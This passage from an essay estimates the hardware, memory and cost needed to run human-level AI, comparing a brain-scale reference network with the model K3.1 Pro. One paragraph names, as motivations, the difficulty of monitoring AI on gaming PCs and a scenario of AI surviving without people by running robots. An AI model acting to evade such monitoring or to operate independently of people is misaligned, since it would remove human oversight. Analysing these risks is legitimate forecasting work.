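K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming and system-administration tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Agent Arena, which rates models using more than 17,500 real working sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall. If K3.1 Pro does a task as well as a skilled person, about eight GPUs and 1.6 terabytes are enough for that task. A growing range of programming and office work therefore needs far less than the reference network's 100 terabytes.

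This evidence can only set an upper limit on the memory needed. When the model fails a task, the cause may be its training rather than too little memory. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on a widely used index of AI ability, 11 points more than K3, with the same number of weights. More training made the model more capable without increasing the memory it needs. The models ranked above it on Agent Arena may be larger or just better trained, and their makers rarely publish their sizes.

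K3.1 Pro also doesn't test what Byrnes and Cannell disagree about most. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can't show how much spare capacity a system needs to learn from experience as quickly as a person does. It is 16 to 160 times larger than the estimate of 10 to 100 gigabytes, but that doesn't refute the estimate. Byrnes thinks language models already store far more facts than people do, and he expects human-level AI to use a different, more efficient method, though nobody has demonstrated one. K3.1 Pro's success makes it less likely that human-level AI will need 10¹⁴ weights, but it isn't evidence that a gaming PC will be enough.

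### Running one copy and running many

People ask how much hardware human-level AI needs for different reasons, which can call for different estimates. One of Byrnes's reasons is that governments can hardly monitor AI that runs on any gaming PC. This concern depends on the smallest machine that can run one copy. Another is whether AI could survive without people by running a growing number of robots. That depends on the hardware needed per copy, and he notes that the scenario would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs.

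Whether a network can run at all depends mostly on having enough storage, even if that storage is slow. Twenty-five solid-state drives of 4 terabytes each would hold the reference network's weights. At 7 gigabytes per second per drive, they would take about ten minutes to supply the reads for one second of brain activity, or about half an hour with the waste from flash memory's large blocks. Such a machine would be too slow for conversation, but it should still count in an estimate of whether the network can run. Byrnes uses the same kind of reasoning to doubt Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could run a human-level mind on a 286, a chip from 1982. The 286 can address only 16 megabytes, which Byrnes thinks is too little knowledge for a complicated world, and it is too slow to compensate by recalculating.

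Bandwidth affects how fast one copy of a network can run. The 500 reference chips have enough bandwidth to run the reference network at 40 times biological speed, although latency would probably limit it to a lower speed. K3 already produces text much faster than a person speaks, and Moonshot AI sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster than the standard version. These speeds don't show that either model is a human-level mind running fast, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a human thought.

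The hardware needed to run many copies depends on whether they can share weights. The same 500 chips could run 40 copies of the reference network at normal speed if the weights never changed. K3 shares weights between users more efficiently, because batching lets one fetch of the weights serve several users. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens per second per GPU when each user received 50 tokens per second. That would be about 120 users per GPU if every token were output, but the token count appears to include prompts, so the true number of users is probably much lower.

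The same test gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens, which works out at about $2.20 per GPU per hour for a large cloud company. Applying that rate to the reference chip shows how much the choice of question changes the answer:

| What the buyer gets | Reference chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, with no allowance for memory | 0.25 | $0.55 |
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 8 | $18 |
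| One of 40 copies of the reference network with shared weights | 12.5 | $27 |
| One copy of the reference network | 500 | $1,100 |
| One copy at eight bytes per synapse | 4,000 | $8,800 |

A customer who uses K3.1 Pro through Moonshot AI pays less than a whole copy costs, because many customers share it. Huxiu gives the price as $10 per million output tokens, so an hour of continuous output at 50 tokens per second costs $1.80, plus $2 per million input tokens.

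Electricity would make up less than a tenth of these costs. Byrnes argues that nobody would mind if a computer used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, since 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The 500 chips would use about 50,000 times as much power as a brain, which would cost $100 an hour.

Learning could raise the cost per copy far more. If each of the 40 copies of the reference network changed its own weights, together they would need up to 20,000 chips instead of 500, and the cost per copy would rise from $27 to as much as $1,100 an hour. Copies that stored only their differences from a shared set of weights would cost less, provided they had not learned too much.
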